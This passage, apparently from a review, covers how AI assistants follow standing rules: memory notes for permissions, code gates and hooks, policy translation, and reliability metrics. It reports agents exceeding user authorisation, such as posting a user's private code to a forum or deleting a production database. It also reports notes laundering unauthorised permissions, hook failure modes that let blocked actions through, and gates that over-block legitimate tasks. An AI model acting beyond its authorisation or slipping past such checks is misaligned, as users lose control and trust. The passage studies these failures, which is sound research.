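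Researchers have since improved the distillation. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains a model on text it generates without the instruction, using a copy that has the instruction as its teacher. On maths problems, where the extra context held lessons from earlier attempts, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 75.0% to 79.7% with this method and to 78.5% with the older one. *Latent Harness* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and learns small shifts in its activations that reproduce the effects of seven short instructions, such as one to answer concisely. Written feedback can also train the reward model, which does the grading. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert's comments alone taught the reward model as much as the comments combined with the expert's deliberation and scores.

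A better score after distillation doesn't establish that the model absorbed the content of its instructions. When *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) replaced worked solutions in the teacher's context with one-word styles such as "Brief" or "Decisive", performance still rose substantially, sometimes by more than with the correct solutions.

These methods mostly target behaviour that many tasks share, so they are poorly suited to a personal rule about lunch. *SkillCore* (2026) trains general procedures into the weights and supplies task-specific skills as text. Under a similar division, an assistant might learn in training that a one-off permission expires when the task ends, while the user's own rules stay in notes.

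### Actions outside the user's authorisation

An assistant can also exceed its instructions on the first day, before it has any notes to misread. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. They turned these into a benchmark of 286 tasks called AuthorizationBench. Each task has a contract

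$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ lists what would count as completing the task, and $\mathcal{O}$ lists the actions outside the authorisation. A run oversteps if the agent takes any action in $\mathcal{O}$, whether or not it causes harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts the user's sensitive code there, under the user's name.

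Four models attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses. They overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations of model, effort and harness ranged from 10.5% (with GPT-5.6 Sol) to 26.6% (with GLM 5.3). More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). The agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they finished the task, so finishing did not mean that they had stayed within bounds.

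Zhang and colleagues built each task around a situation likely to lead an agent to overstep, and deliberately left the forbidden action possible in the sandbox. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them therefore goes too far. Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when given malicious text meant to mislead them. One of the ordinary pressures is an earlier instruction that has expired but still seems to apply, much like when an assistant remembers "you needn't ask me about this one".

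Careful readers can disagree about what a user has authorised. A person checked 100 of the runs without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, and disagreed with the judge in three about whether the agent had overstepped. In one of these, the user had asked the agent to send the dates from their show records to a booking agent. The forbidden action was sending the full export, which included guest lists and access codes. The agent sent the dates along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought this was more than the user had authorised, while the AI judge considered the additions useful context.

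Both readings are reasonable. A booking agent can do little with a date and no city, but the user might have wanted to keep the ticket tier private. The same question arises if an assistant told to "send my free times on Friday" adds that the user is at the dentist from 12:30. The request doesn't specify how much context to include with the times, so a benchmark can score such cases only by choosing a boundary in advance.

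### Asking too little and asking too much

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask the user. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and domain, but it doesn't establish that asking caused the improvement, because agents may ask more readily in tasks where the boundary is easier to see. The simulated user also answered at once and always refused a forbidden action, which busy users often fail to do.

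Asking questions can also frustrate users. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents handled delegated work and found 6,623 reported failures. In 498 of these (7.5%), the agent had acted outside the task, and in 276 (4.2%) it had taken a consequential action without asking. Only 81 (1.2%) were complaints that an agent had asked when it should have carried on.

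These shares don't measure how often each failure happens. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than a needless question, and most of the posts came from programmers. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of the failures, the number who had experienced each one was unrelated to its share of the Reddit reports. The severity ratings are better evidence. Unnecessary questions scored 1.93 out of 5, among the lowest of the 23 kinds of failure, whereas bypassing a security control scored 4.24. Participants also considered a failure to ask more serious and harder to notice than the average failure. A user sees a needless question immediately but may not notice a missing one until, for example, two people arrive for the same hour.

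For a single decision, then, it is usually better to ask. This is less clear over many decisions, because people who constantly get requests for approval may stop reading them. They may also tell the assistant to stop asking, which is how every permission note in *The Memory Trap* began. Asking about trivial matters can therefore lead users to give an instruction that later stops the assistant from asking about serious ones.

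In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review 695 incidents and note that users often have to choose between letting an agent run to the end and approving every step. They argue that users need controls between full delegation and full manual work. For the calendar, such a control could let the assistant book over tentative holds without asking but require it to ask before booking over anything confirmed.

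### Recording who, what and until when

If notes lose the limits of a permission, one answer is to make the assistant write those limits down. Liang and colleagues suggest that a note record the task, the occasion and the person who granted the permission. The assistant could then save this after the exchange about lunch:

> On Wednesday the user let me book Friday's lunch with Ana over the "squash?" hold without asking. This permission was for that booking only.

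The model could also save nothing. It doesn't need to record a permission that has already served its purpose, and in the experiments models without any memory rarely acted unsafely. The reminder to keep a note about the user may have encouraged models to record something that wasn't worth keeping.

But many permissions last for weeks and change during that time. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested how well models keep track of them. One model, the writer, turned a simulated organisation's history of permissions into notes. Another, the executor, received a request and had only the notes to go on. The notes were either free text or structured records of what each permission covered and which message it came from. The writer either saw the whole history at once or updated its notes as each part arrived. The figures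 are averages over tasks in procurement, cybersecurity and finance.

| How the writer kept its notes | Unauthorised requests carried out (%) | Authorised requests carried out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history at once | 1.3 | 97.4 |
| Structured records, whole history at once | 0.8 | 95.9 |
| Free text, updated in stages | 14.9 | 90.2 |
| Structured records, updated in stages | 27.7 | 94.5 |
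| Structured records, rebuilt from the whole history every three stages | 4.3 | 96.0 |

Structured records did worst when notes were updated in stages, which is how personal assistants usually update them. Adding a free-text field for remarks reduced the rate of unauthorised actions to 14.7%, perhaps because fixed fields alone leave no room for qualifications.

In one case, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier and later narrowed the permission to lunches. A purchasing record then happened to list the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer copied that category into the permission, and the executor ordered refreshments. A wrong entry in a tidy record looks as official as a correct one. When the records wrongly authorised a request, executors carried it out in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected only the records, executors did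 so in 1 of 390 trials.

That last result looks much more hopeful than the finding in *The Memory Trap* that narrow notes still do harm, but the tasks were different. Cerruti and colleagues chose executors that had followed correct notes perfectly, and each request either matched or did not match a written permission on a specific point, such as the category of purchase. In *The Memory Trap*, the model had to infer that permission to delete a file is irrelevant to a care visit. Precise notes probably help most when the later request can be compared with them point by point.

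Recording who granted a permission also guards against permissions that nobody with authority granted. When the researchers added the executor's own log of its decisions to the history, writers created 171 permissions based only on the log, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. An assistant that logs "booked lunch over the squash hold" could similarly come to treat its own action as the user's policy. Deleting every permission that cited someone without the authority to grant it reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%. But it also reduced authorised actions from 93.1% to 53.2%, because many valid permissions cited a colleague as well.

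*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer filter. It labels each stored statement with its kind, from a mere description up to a permission, and with the strongest kind its source is allowed to establish. It then treats the statement as the weaker of the two kinds. If an email contains "she never minds being double-booked", the assistant can report that the email says so but can't treat it as the user's rule.

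How long a rule applies is the easiest limit to write down, but that limit can still fail. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, usually with no way to notice. An end date doesn't help if the harness ignores it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested the memory system mem0, which in one setting marked a revoked record as expired but still returned it in searches.

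## Turning a written rule into code that enforces it

The calendar rule has the form "every time X, always do Y". Anthropic advises users of Claude Code to write such an instruction as a hook if the behaviour has to happen reliably, because the model may not run a program when the decision is left to it. It gives the same advice about prohibitions, because Claude follows a written "never do this" most of the time but can break it in a long session or an ambiguous situation. Anything that must not happen therefore needs a deterministic check, which always gives the same result for the same input.

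### How a hook works

According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code runs hooks at fixed points, such as just before or after a tool call. To control the create_event tool, the user adds a settings file entry that names the point, the tool and a command to run. When the model outputs a create_event call, the harness holds it and passes the command a short record with the tool's name and arguments.

Like every program, the command returns a number called an exit code when it ends. Code 2 blocks the call, and the harness adds the command's error message to the context so that the model can correct its mistake. Code 0 lets the call go on to the usual permission checks. For finer control, the command can return a written decision to deny the call, allow it or ask the user. If several hooks return different decisions, the harness applies the most restrictive one. A denial holds even when the user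 has switched off permission prompts, although on some personal set-ups an extension can approve a call that a hook blocked.

The harness always runs the hook, but some hooks leave the decision to a model. Some hooks run fixed code. A prompt hook sends the proposed call to a Claude model, which decides whether it may proceed, and an agent hook lets a model read files and use tools before it decides. An agent hook that checks for scheduling conflicts would run before every create_event call, but could still allow one booking and block an identical one.

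If a hook's command crashes, the harness by default reports an error and lets the action proceed. A calendar hook with an expired password might therefore let every booking through, unless the user has set failures to block. If another program prints text before the hook's written decision, the harness treats all the output as plain text and ignores a denial without reporting an error.

A hook also covers only the tools named in its entry. Anthropic warns that a hook on the file-editing tools misses files that Claude changes with a shell command. A hook on create_event wouldn't run if the model used a different tool to move an existing event onto the dentist's appointment.

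### The calendar rule as code

The simplest gate blocks create_event until the model has searched the right hours:

```
after list_events(calendar, from, to) succeeds:
    record the calendar, from, to and the current time

before create_event(start, end):
    for each calendar in [work, family]:
        if no recorded search of this calendar
           covers start to end and is under 10 minutes old:
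            block the call and return
            "Search this calendar from start to end first"
```

This gate enforces only the order of the two actions. Once the model has searched Friday from noon to one, the gate allows the lunch regardless of what the search found. The model still has to notice the dentist's appointment and ask about it.

To detect the clash itself, the code has to test whether two events overlap. Suppose the new event runs from $s_1$ to $e_1$ and an existing one from $s_2$ to $e_2$. They don't overlap if one ends before or exactly when the other starts, so that $e_1 \le s_2$ or $e_2 \le s_1$. In every other case they do:

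$$s_1 < e_2 \quad \text{and} \quad s_2 < e_1$$

Two events conflict if each starts before the other ends. Lunch from noon to 1:00 conflicts with a dentist's appointment from 12:30 to 1:15, because noon is before 1:15 and 12:30 is before 1:00. A meeting that starts at 1:00 doesn't conflict with the lunch, because it starts exactly when the lunch ends, but it would if the code used $\le$ instead of $<$.

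A programmer can build this test into the create_event tool:

```
create_event(title, start, end):
    clashes = empty list
    for each calendar in [work, family]:
        if the calendar cannot be read:
            return "Not added: calendar unavailable"
        for each event within a day of start or end:
            if event is a birthday or public holiday: skip it
            gap = 30 minutes if event is elsewhere, otherwise 0
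            if start < event.end + gap
               and event.start < end + gap:
                add event to clashes
    if clashes is empty or the user approved this booking:
        save the event
    otherwise:
        return the clashes and "Not added: ask the user"
```

With this tool, the assistant runs the check even if the harness has lost the rule or the model doesn't recognise that the rule applies. The model only has to pass the question to the tool.

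The programmer has to decide how to handle things the written rule leaves open, such as travel time and birthdays. The code also produces a result in cases the programmer never considered. This version, for example, treats the tentative squash hold as a clash because no line exempts it. Outlook's checkbox for declining conflicting invitations runs code of this kind, for which Microsoft made the decisions.

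Some choices come up only when the rule is written as code. The author has to decide whether to block a booking when the calendar service is down, and how old a search can be before it no longer counts. Two assistants could each find the same hour free and both book it, unless the tool locks the calendar between checking and saving. If the user's approval is an argument that the model fills in, a model that mistakes "sounds good" for approval can approve its own booking. A button that only the user can press is a safer source of approval.

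Software can also carry out the missing step itself. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant with the rule that turning on the air conditioning should close any window open more than 20%. A model translates the rule into a trigger, a tool that reads the window positions, a threshold and a command to close each window open beyond that threshold. The equivalent for the calendar would be to run list_events whenever the model proposed an event. If the software can't validate the arguments of a translated command, it drops the command and keeps the rule only as advice. A user who isn't told might think the rule is still enforced.

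### Which rules belong in code

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for asking a model in writing to obey a rule. The paper recommends matching the method to the rule. Code can enforce a precise rule, such as a list of forbidden words or a restriction on who can change a database. A vague aim, such as avoiding flattery, has no fixed test, so the best available method works only most of the time. Relying on a request is a mistake when code could enforce the rule. Baracaldo's example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

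Baracaldo doesn't object to also stating the rule in the prompt as guidance for the model. A calendar user would benefit from having both the prompt and the gate, because a model that has read the rule will usually search first and ask a sensible question, and the gate catches the cases where it doesn't. If the rule were only in the code, the model might propose a blocked booking every time and have to recover.

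One instruction can contain both a rule that code can check and a rule that requires judgment. In "Don't double-book me or put anything demanding after a hard meeting", code can check for double-booking. A programmer could approximate "hard" as "longer than two hours", but the check would then misjudge the same meetings every week, so the second half of the instruction is better left as text.

### Automatic translation with NOMOS

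Most users can't write a gate, so a model would have to write it for them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how this goes wrong. Their system translates a written policy into a gate in four passes:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed list that a person prepared. It does this five times, and the system keeps only rules that a majority of the runs produce.
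3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code compares each proposed rule with the tool descriptions, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. **Materialise.** Ordinary code saves the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

A finished rule names a condition and the tools it controls. A "forbidden" rule blocks those tools while the condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks them until the condition holds. If the gate (the code that enforces the rule) lacks the relevant fact, it blocks the call under a precondition rule but allows it under a forbidden rule. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the model can't satisfy a rule by writing that the user has approved.

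The most instructive fault was in a rule the model wrote from a shop's customer-service policy. The policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action, and the model's rule blocked every tool until authentication. Two of the blocked tools looked up customers by email or by name and zip code. These lookups were the only way to authenticate anyone, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

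The same thing could happen with "check my calendar before you do anything with it". A literal translation would block list_events, create_event and delete_event until the assistant had searched the calendar. But only list_events can search it, so the assistant could never start. To prevent this, the resolve pass uses a table, $\mathrm{Enable}(\pi)$, of the tools that can satisfy each condition $\pi$, and removes them from the set $T$ of blocked tools:

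$$T' = T \setminus \mathrm{Enable}(\pi) = \{\text{create\_event},\ \text{delete\_event}\}$$

The check examines one rule at a time, so it misses deadlocks between rules. For example, if one rule blocked searching until the assistant had asked the user, and another blocked asking until it had searched, both rules would pass.

Other faulty rules controlled no particular tool or depended on an argument the tool didn't have. One would have required the user's approval just to look up a flight's status. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes, including writing a rule that would have refused every call.

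Yu and colleagues tested the gates on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent was gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules repaired or rejected as faulty | 36.7% (29 of 79) | 13.2% (7 of 53) |
| Rules in the final gate | 10 | 5 |
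| Data-changing calls that broke the policy, without the gate | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| The same, with the gate | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed without the gate | 39.2% | 52.4% |
| Tasks completed with the gate | 47.6% | 50.2% |

The agent is far weaker than the leading models, which would probably break fewer rules without a gate. The starting rates also depend on how strictly the policy is read. If one "yes" from the user can cover several changes, they fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, but the improvement is still large. In the airline test, the agent made 116 changes with the gate and 353 without it. The gated agent didn't complete fewer tasks, because a forbidden change usually made the task fail anyway. The gain on a single attempt was within the margin of error, but pass^3, the chance of succeeding on all three attempts, rose significantly from 23.0% to 37.0%.

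In the retail test, more than half of the remaining violations were of two clauses for which the system had produced no rule. A gate gives no warning when the translation into code misses a clause.

A generated rule can also pass every structural check and still mean the opposite of the sentence it came from. A telecom policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. The team caught the error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations in which the agent ran without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

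### Legitimate work that the gate blocked

Yu and colleagues also ran the gates on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks, and measured the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completed. That share fell from 75.0% to 70.0% for travel and from 79.2% to 70.8% for banking, differences small enough to be due to chance. It fell from 87.5% to 65.0% for office work and from 90.5% to 14.3% for the messaging program Slack.

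The main cause was a rule that let the agent act only on people, addresses and links the user had named. Many messaging tasks involve things the agent finds while working, such as an article a colleague posted. A calendar assistant under this rule couldn't invite "everyone on that email thread", because the user hadn't named them.

Two faults directly involved calendars. In the first, the gate refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because its list of verbs for requesting changes didn't include "add". In the second, the policy allowed only events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the translated rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. So when the user asked the agent to send an email, the gate let it create an unrelated event.

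The gate refused some actions by design. In one conversation, the user approved a flight booking, but a formatting error made the first attempt fail. The gate counted the approval as used and blocked the retry, so the agent handed the user to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this behaviour, arguing that a retry may differ from what the user approved. For a small purchase such as lunch, most users would probably prefer the retry.

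### Policy languages, proofs and model checkers

Translating a written rule into code has become cheap. In *ActPlane* (2026), a coding agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies into rules for an operating system at $0.028 each, compared with an estimated $11 for an engineer. All the rules compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. But compiling shows only that a rule is valid code, and one sentence can have several valid translations. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) warns that repeated runs on the same sentence may produce different translations. If a user makes a small edit to the calendar rule and has it translated again, the new gate could therefore define "conflict" differently.

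Specialised policy languages allow more checks. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model write rules in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. Ordinary software checked for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and another model judged whether the rules matched the original text.

Mondl and colleagues started from an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 of the rules and found no violations of those 23 in 300 runs with their safeguards in place. Mondl and colleagues' Cedar rules blocked 167 of the same runs, which they attribute to wider coverage of the policy. However, the blocked runs included 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record, and the experiment didn't measure how much useful work the rules would have stopped.

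Cedar also evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones. The calendar gate depends on whether a search came before the booking, and Mondl and colleagues leave rules about order to future work. The harness could work around this by keeping the record itself and adding "these hours searched" to each request.

Formal verification can prove that code meets a specification for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone tried. In the system that Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe, a model writes a policy function $p$ along with conditions that should hold before and after it runs:

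$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

This notation means that if $C_{\text{pre}}$ is true when $p$ starts, $C_{\text{post}}$ will be true when it finishes. For the calendar, $C_{\text{pre}}$ could require the new event to end after it starts, and $C_{\text{post}}$ could require that $p$ never allow an event that overlaps another. A program called Nagini tries to prove this, and if the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the code.

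The proof doesn't cover the whole system. While the agent works, another model reads its output and fills in the function's arguments. If that model enters Thursday when the lunch is on Friday, the verified function will check the wrong day, even though it works as proved.

Miculicich and colleagues also compared ways of responding to a violation, in tests where the agent received malicious input. When the system ended the whole task, the agent completed no tasks. When the system stopped only the offending tool call, the agent completed 44.6% of tasks, and when it also explained the violation and asked for a new plan, the agent completed 63.3%. A calendar gate should therefore return a useful message, such as a list of the hours the model still has to search.

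A model can also read the conversation and judge each call the agent proposes. When Yu and colleagues built such a checker, the agent completed about as many airline tasks as with their gate. But conversations took 74% longer, and the checker used 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while the gate used none. With a weaker model as the checker, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks, half the rate with the gate.

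A language model used as a checker can at least try to apply a rule such as "nothing demanding after a hard meeting". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that nobody has specified exactly what such a checker will allow, so nobody can prove that it applies a policy consistently.

### Whether the code means what the sentence meant

None of these methods can prove that the code matches the user's sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what a proof would have to show. The sentence $N$ and the formal policy $P$ must agree about every action $a$ in every state $s$ that the system can reach:

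$$\mathrm{allow}_N(s, a) = \mathrm{allow}_P(s, a) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

A computer can work out the right-hand side by running the code. The left-hand side requires interpreting the sentence, and if a model does this, the comparison is only as reliable as that model. For the squash hold, there may be no correct value until the user decides what "conflict" means.

The paper divides this into three unsolved problems. The first is defining the rule's terms, such as "conflict", in a form the code can evaluate. The second is finding out whether restricting how people phrase rules would make the comparison dependable. The third is building a translator that has a limit on how far its code can depart from the rule and can update the code as the rule changes.

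NOMOS's fixed list of conditions helps with the first problem, but its checks can't establish that a condition means the same as the clause. For example, one airline clause reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." For basic economy bookings, the translated rule blocked every use of the tool that changes flights or cabins, including cabin upgrades that kept the same flights, which another clause allows. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it.

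Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's proofs also depend on the user confirming that the conditions match what the user meant. Someone who can't read code could check examples instead. The software could show that its gate blocks lunch during the time held for squash and allows lunch just before a one o'clock meeting, and the user could correct either result. This would find mistakes only in the cases shown.

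### When users write their own permission rules

Even code that translates a rule perfectly enforces only what the user has decided. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that tested whether people's own rules protect them. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

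One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
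|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than for people who approved each action. The 14.5-point gap with the model-review group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time.

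The main reason was that participants put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Coarse categories partly explain the choice of "ask", since "never spend money" would also have blocked the requested ride to the airport. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, even though every private-data action in the simulation was unrequested.

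The experiment doesn't show why people with their own rules approved more. They may have felt the rules already protected them, but they didn't report feeling more in control than the other groups. The groups also differed in several ways at once, and no real money or data was at stake. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

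Translation errors can't explain the result, because Yan had checked and set each action's category, if it had one, beforehand. Five of the 18 actions belonged to no category and ran automatically. In a separate test, Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 sort real tools into categories based on their descriptions. A "never" rule using the model's labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

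A calendar gate that asks about every clash is also an "ask" rule, so its protection depends on the user's answers. Yan suggests using repeated answers to propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. If the user has booked over "squash?" four weeks in a row, the assistant could offer to treat that hold as free time and keep asking about other clashes. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That would suit an entry on the user's own calendar better than an invitation to Ana, which she may read before the user can withdraw it.

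## Measuring whether the taught behaviour is reliable

A single successful test doesn't show that the assistant follows the calendar rule reliably. A user who has just typed the rule might ask for lunch with Ana and see a list_events call, but an assistant that checked the calendar only half the time would pass that test half the time.

### Small failure rates over many bookings

If misses are independent, an assistant that checks the calendar before 95% of bookings has only a 13% chance of making 40 bookings without a miss ($0.95^{40}$). The chance rises to 67% if it checks before 99% of bookings, and to 96% at 99.9%. Most misses do no harm because the hour is free. If one request in ten clashes with an existing event, an assistant that checks 95% of the time has about an 18% chance of causing at least one double-booking in 40 bookings.

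Failures are often correlated. An assistant with a 5% miss rate might skip the check at random on one request in twenty, or it might skip it on every request worded like "put the dentist in" and never on the rest. In the second case, someone who never uses such wording could add 40 events without a miss. Misses can also cluster within a conversation, because if compaction removes the rule, every later booking is at risk.

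*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 computer tasks. The model failed on nearly the same tasks each time. A single run completed 87.2% of the tasks on average, and only 88.0% were completed in at least one of the five runs. If failures had occurred at random, almost every task would have been completed at least once.

### The probability of succeeding every time

An average over single runs can't distinguish an assistant that consistently fails on some requests from one that fails unpredictably on any of them. Suppose one assistant always handles half of a user's requests correctly and always fails on the rest, while another has a 50% chance of handling each request correctly. Both average 50%. If each request is run four times, the first assistant gets half of the requests right every time, while the second does so for only about 6%.

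*τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure that does separate them. Pass^k is the probability that an assistant succeeds at the same task in all of $k$ independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If the assistant succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

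Suppose the assistant handles the lunch request correctly in 6 of 8 runs. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight, and 15 ways to choose four from the six successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the success rate to the fourth power instead gives 0.32. This method overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

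The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts. Here pass@4 is 1, since any four of the eight runs include a success. Pass@k is suitable when a programmer can test several programs and keep one that works, but not for calendar tasks, where the first attempt may already have sent Ana an invitation.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 had nearly the same average pass rate, at 58.3% and 57.4%. But Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 runs and failed 147 every time, while Kimi-K3 passed 68 in all 20 runs and failed 31 every time. Kimi-K3 passed more tasks at least once, but Astra was far more predictable, so a developer could find out in advance which tasks not to give it.

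### τ-bench and its successors

In τ-bench, the assistant receives a written policy and a set of tools, and a language model plays a customer. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The policies resemble a long list of standing instructions, so the test measures much the same ability as following the calendar rule requires. The original version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *CAST* (2026). τ²-bench added telecom support, where the customer can also use tools, and τ³-bench added spoken conversations and banking tasks.

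In *XYEval* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored between 86% and 97% on single runs of tasks in the older domains of airline, retail and telecom.

The banking tasks are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads the bank's policies over 698 documents, some of which mention tools that the assistant can't use until it finds them. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. Even with the necessary documents already in the context, the best model at the time completed only 39.7% of tasks. Qwen3.8 Max has the highest current score, 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

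*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent in a simulated workday with email, chat and a calendar, where other models play its colleagues. In one task, the agent runs a television schedule and must not offer an advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything correctly in one of three runs and made the offer without approval in the other two.

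The table shows how far scores fall when an assistant has to succeed every time. The banking figures come from *τ-knowledge*, an update by Sierra, which maintains τ-bench.

| Test | Model | One run (%) | Every run (%) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 9.3 | 4 |
| Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4 | 20.6 | 4 |
| CoworkerBench | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2 | 50.0 | 3 |
| Business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 20 |
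| Business tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 45.6 | 20 |
| Business tasks | Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 13.4 | 20 |

The every-run figure for the business tasks is the share of tasks that passed all 20 times. Li and colleagues instead raise each task's success rate to the twentieth power, which gives higher figures for some models, such as 17.6% for Kimi-K3.

Opus 5 passed nearly half of the business tasks 20 times in a row because its failures, like those of GPT-6.2 Astra, fell mostly on particular tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed almost none of them that consistently. On half of the CoworkerBench tasks that Astra passed only sometimes, it did something the task prohibited in at least one failed run.

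When a test is easy for a model, requiring success on every attempt instead of just one can lower the score very little. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one attempt and 97.5% on all four at very high reasoning effort. At low effort, it scored 94.9% and 90.7%. These scores don't predict how often an assistant will skip the calendar check, because the calendar rule requires only a search and perhaps a question.

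Code can also make an agent more consistent. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency as pass^k divided by the single-run score. With Yu and colleagues' gate, this ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.67 over five airline runs.

### Why runs differ

The most obvious cause of inconsistent behaviour is random token sampling. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 50 runs of each of 200 τ²-bench tasks, with the same starting conditions every time. GPT-5-mini succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 123 of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 94. The sampling affected the simulated customer's messages as well as the agent's.

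Developers can set the sampling temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the most likely token, but runs may still differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, but 1,010 if it adds the fours first. A provider's hardware processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but when list_events and create_event are almost equally likely, they can change which one the software chooses, and everything after that can change too.

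*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of batch composition: run the same question in batches with different other questions, and compare the token probabilities until the outputs diverge. This effect can noticeably change results on whole tasks. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), three runs under identical conditions gave different outcomes on 7 tasks for one model and on 21 or 22 for two others. Varshney and Yadav found that their untrained model's scores moved by a few points between runs, even though it always chose the most likely token.

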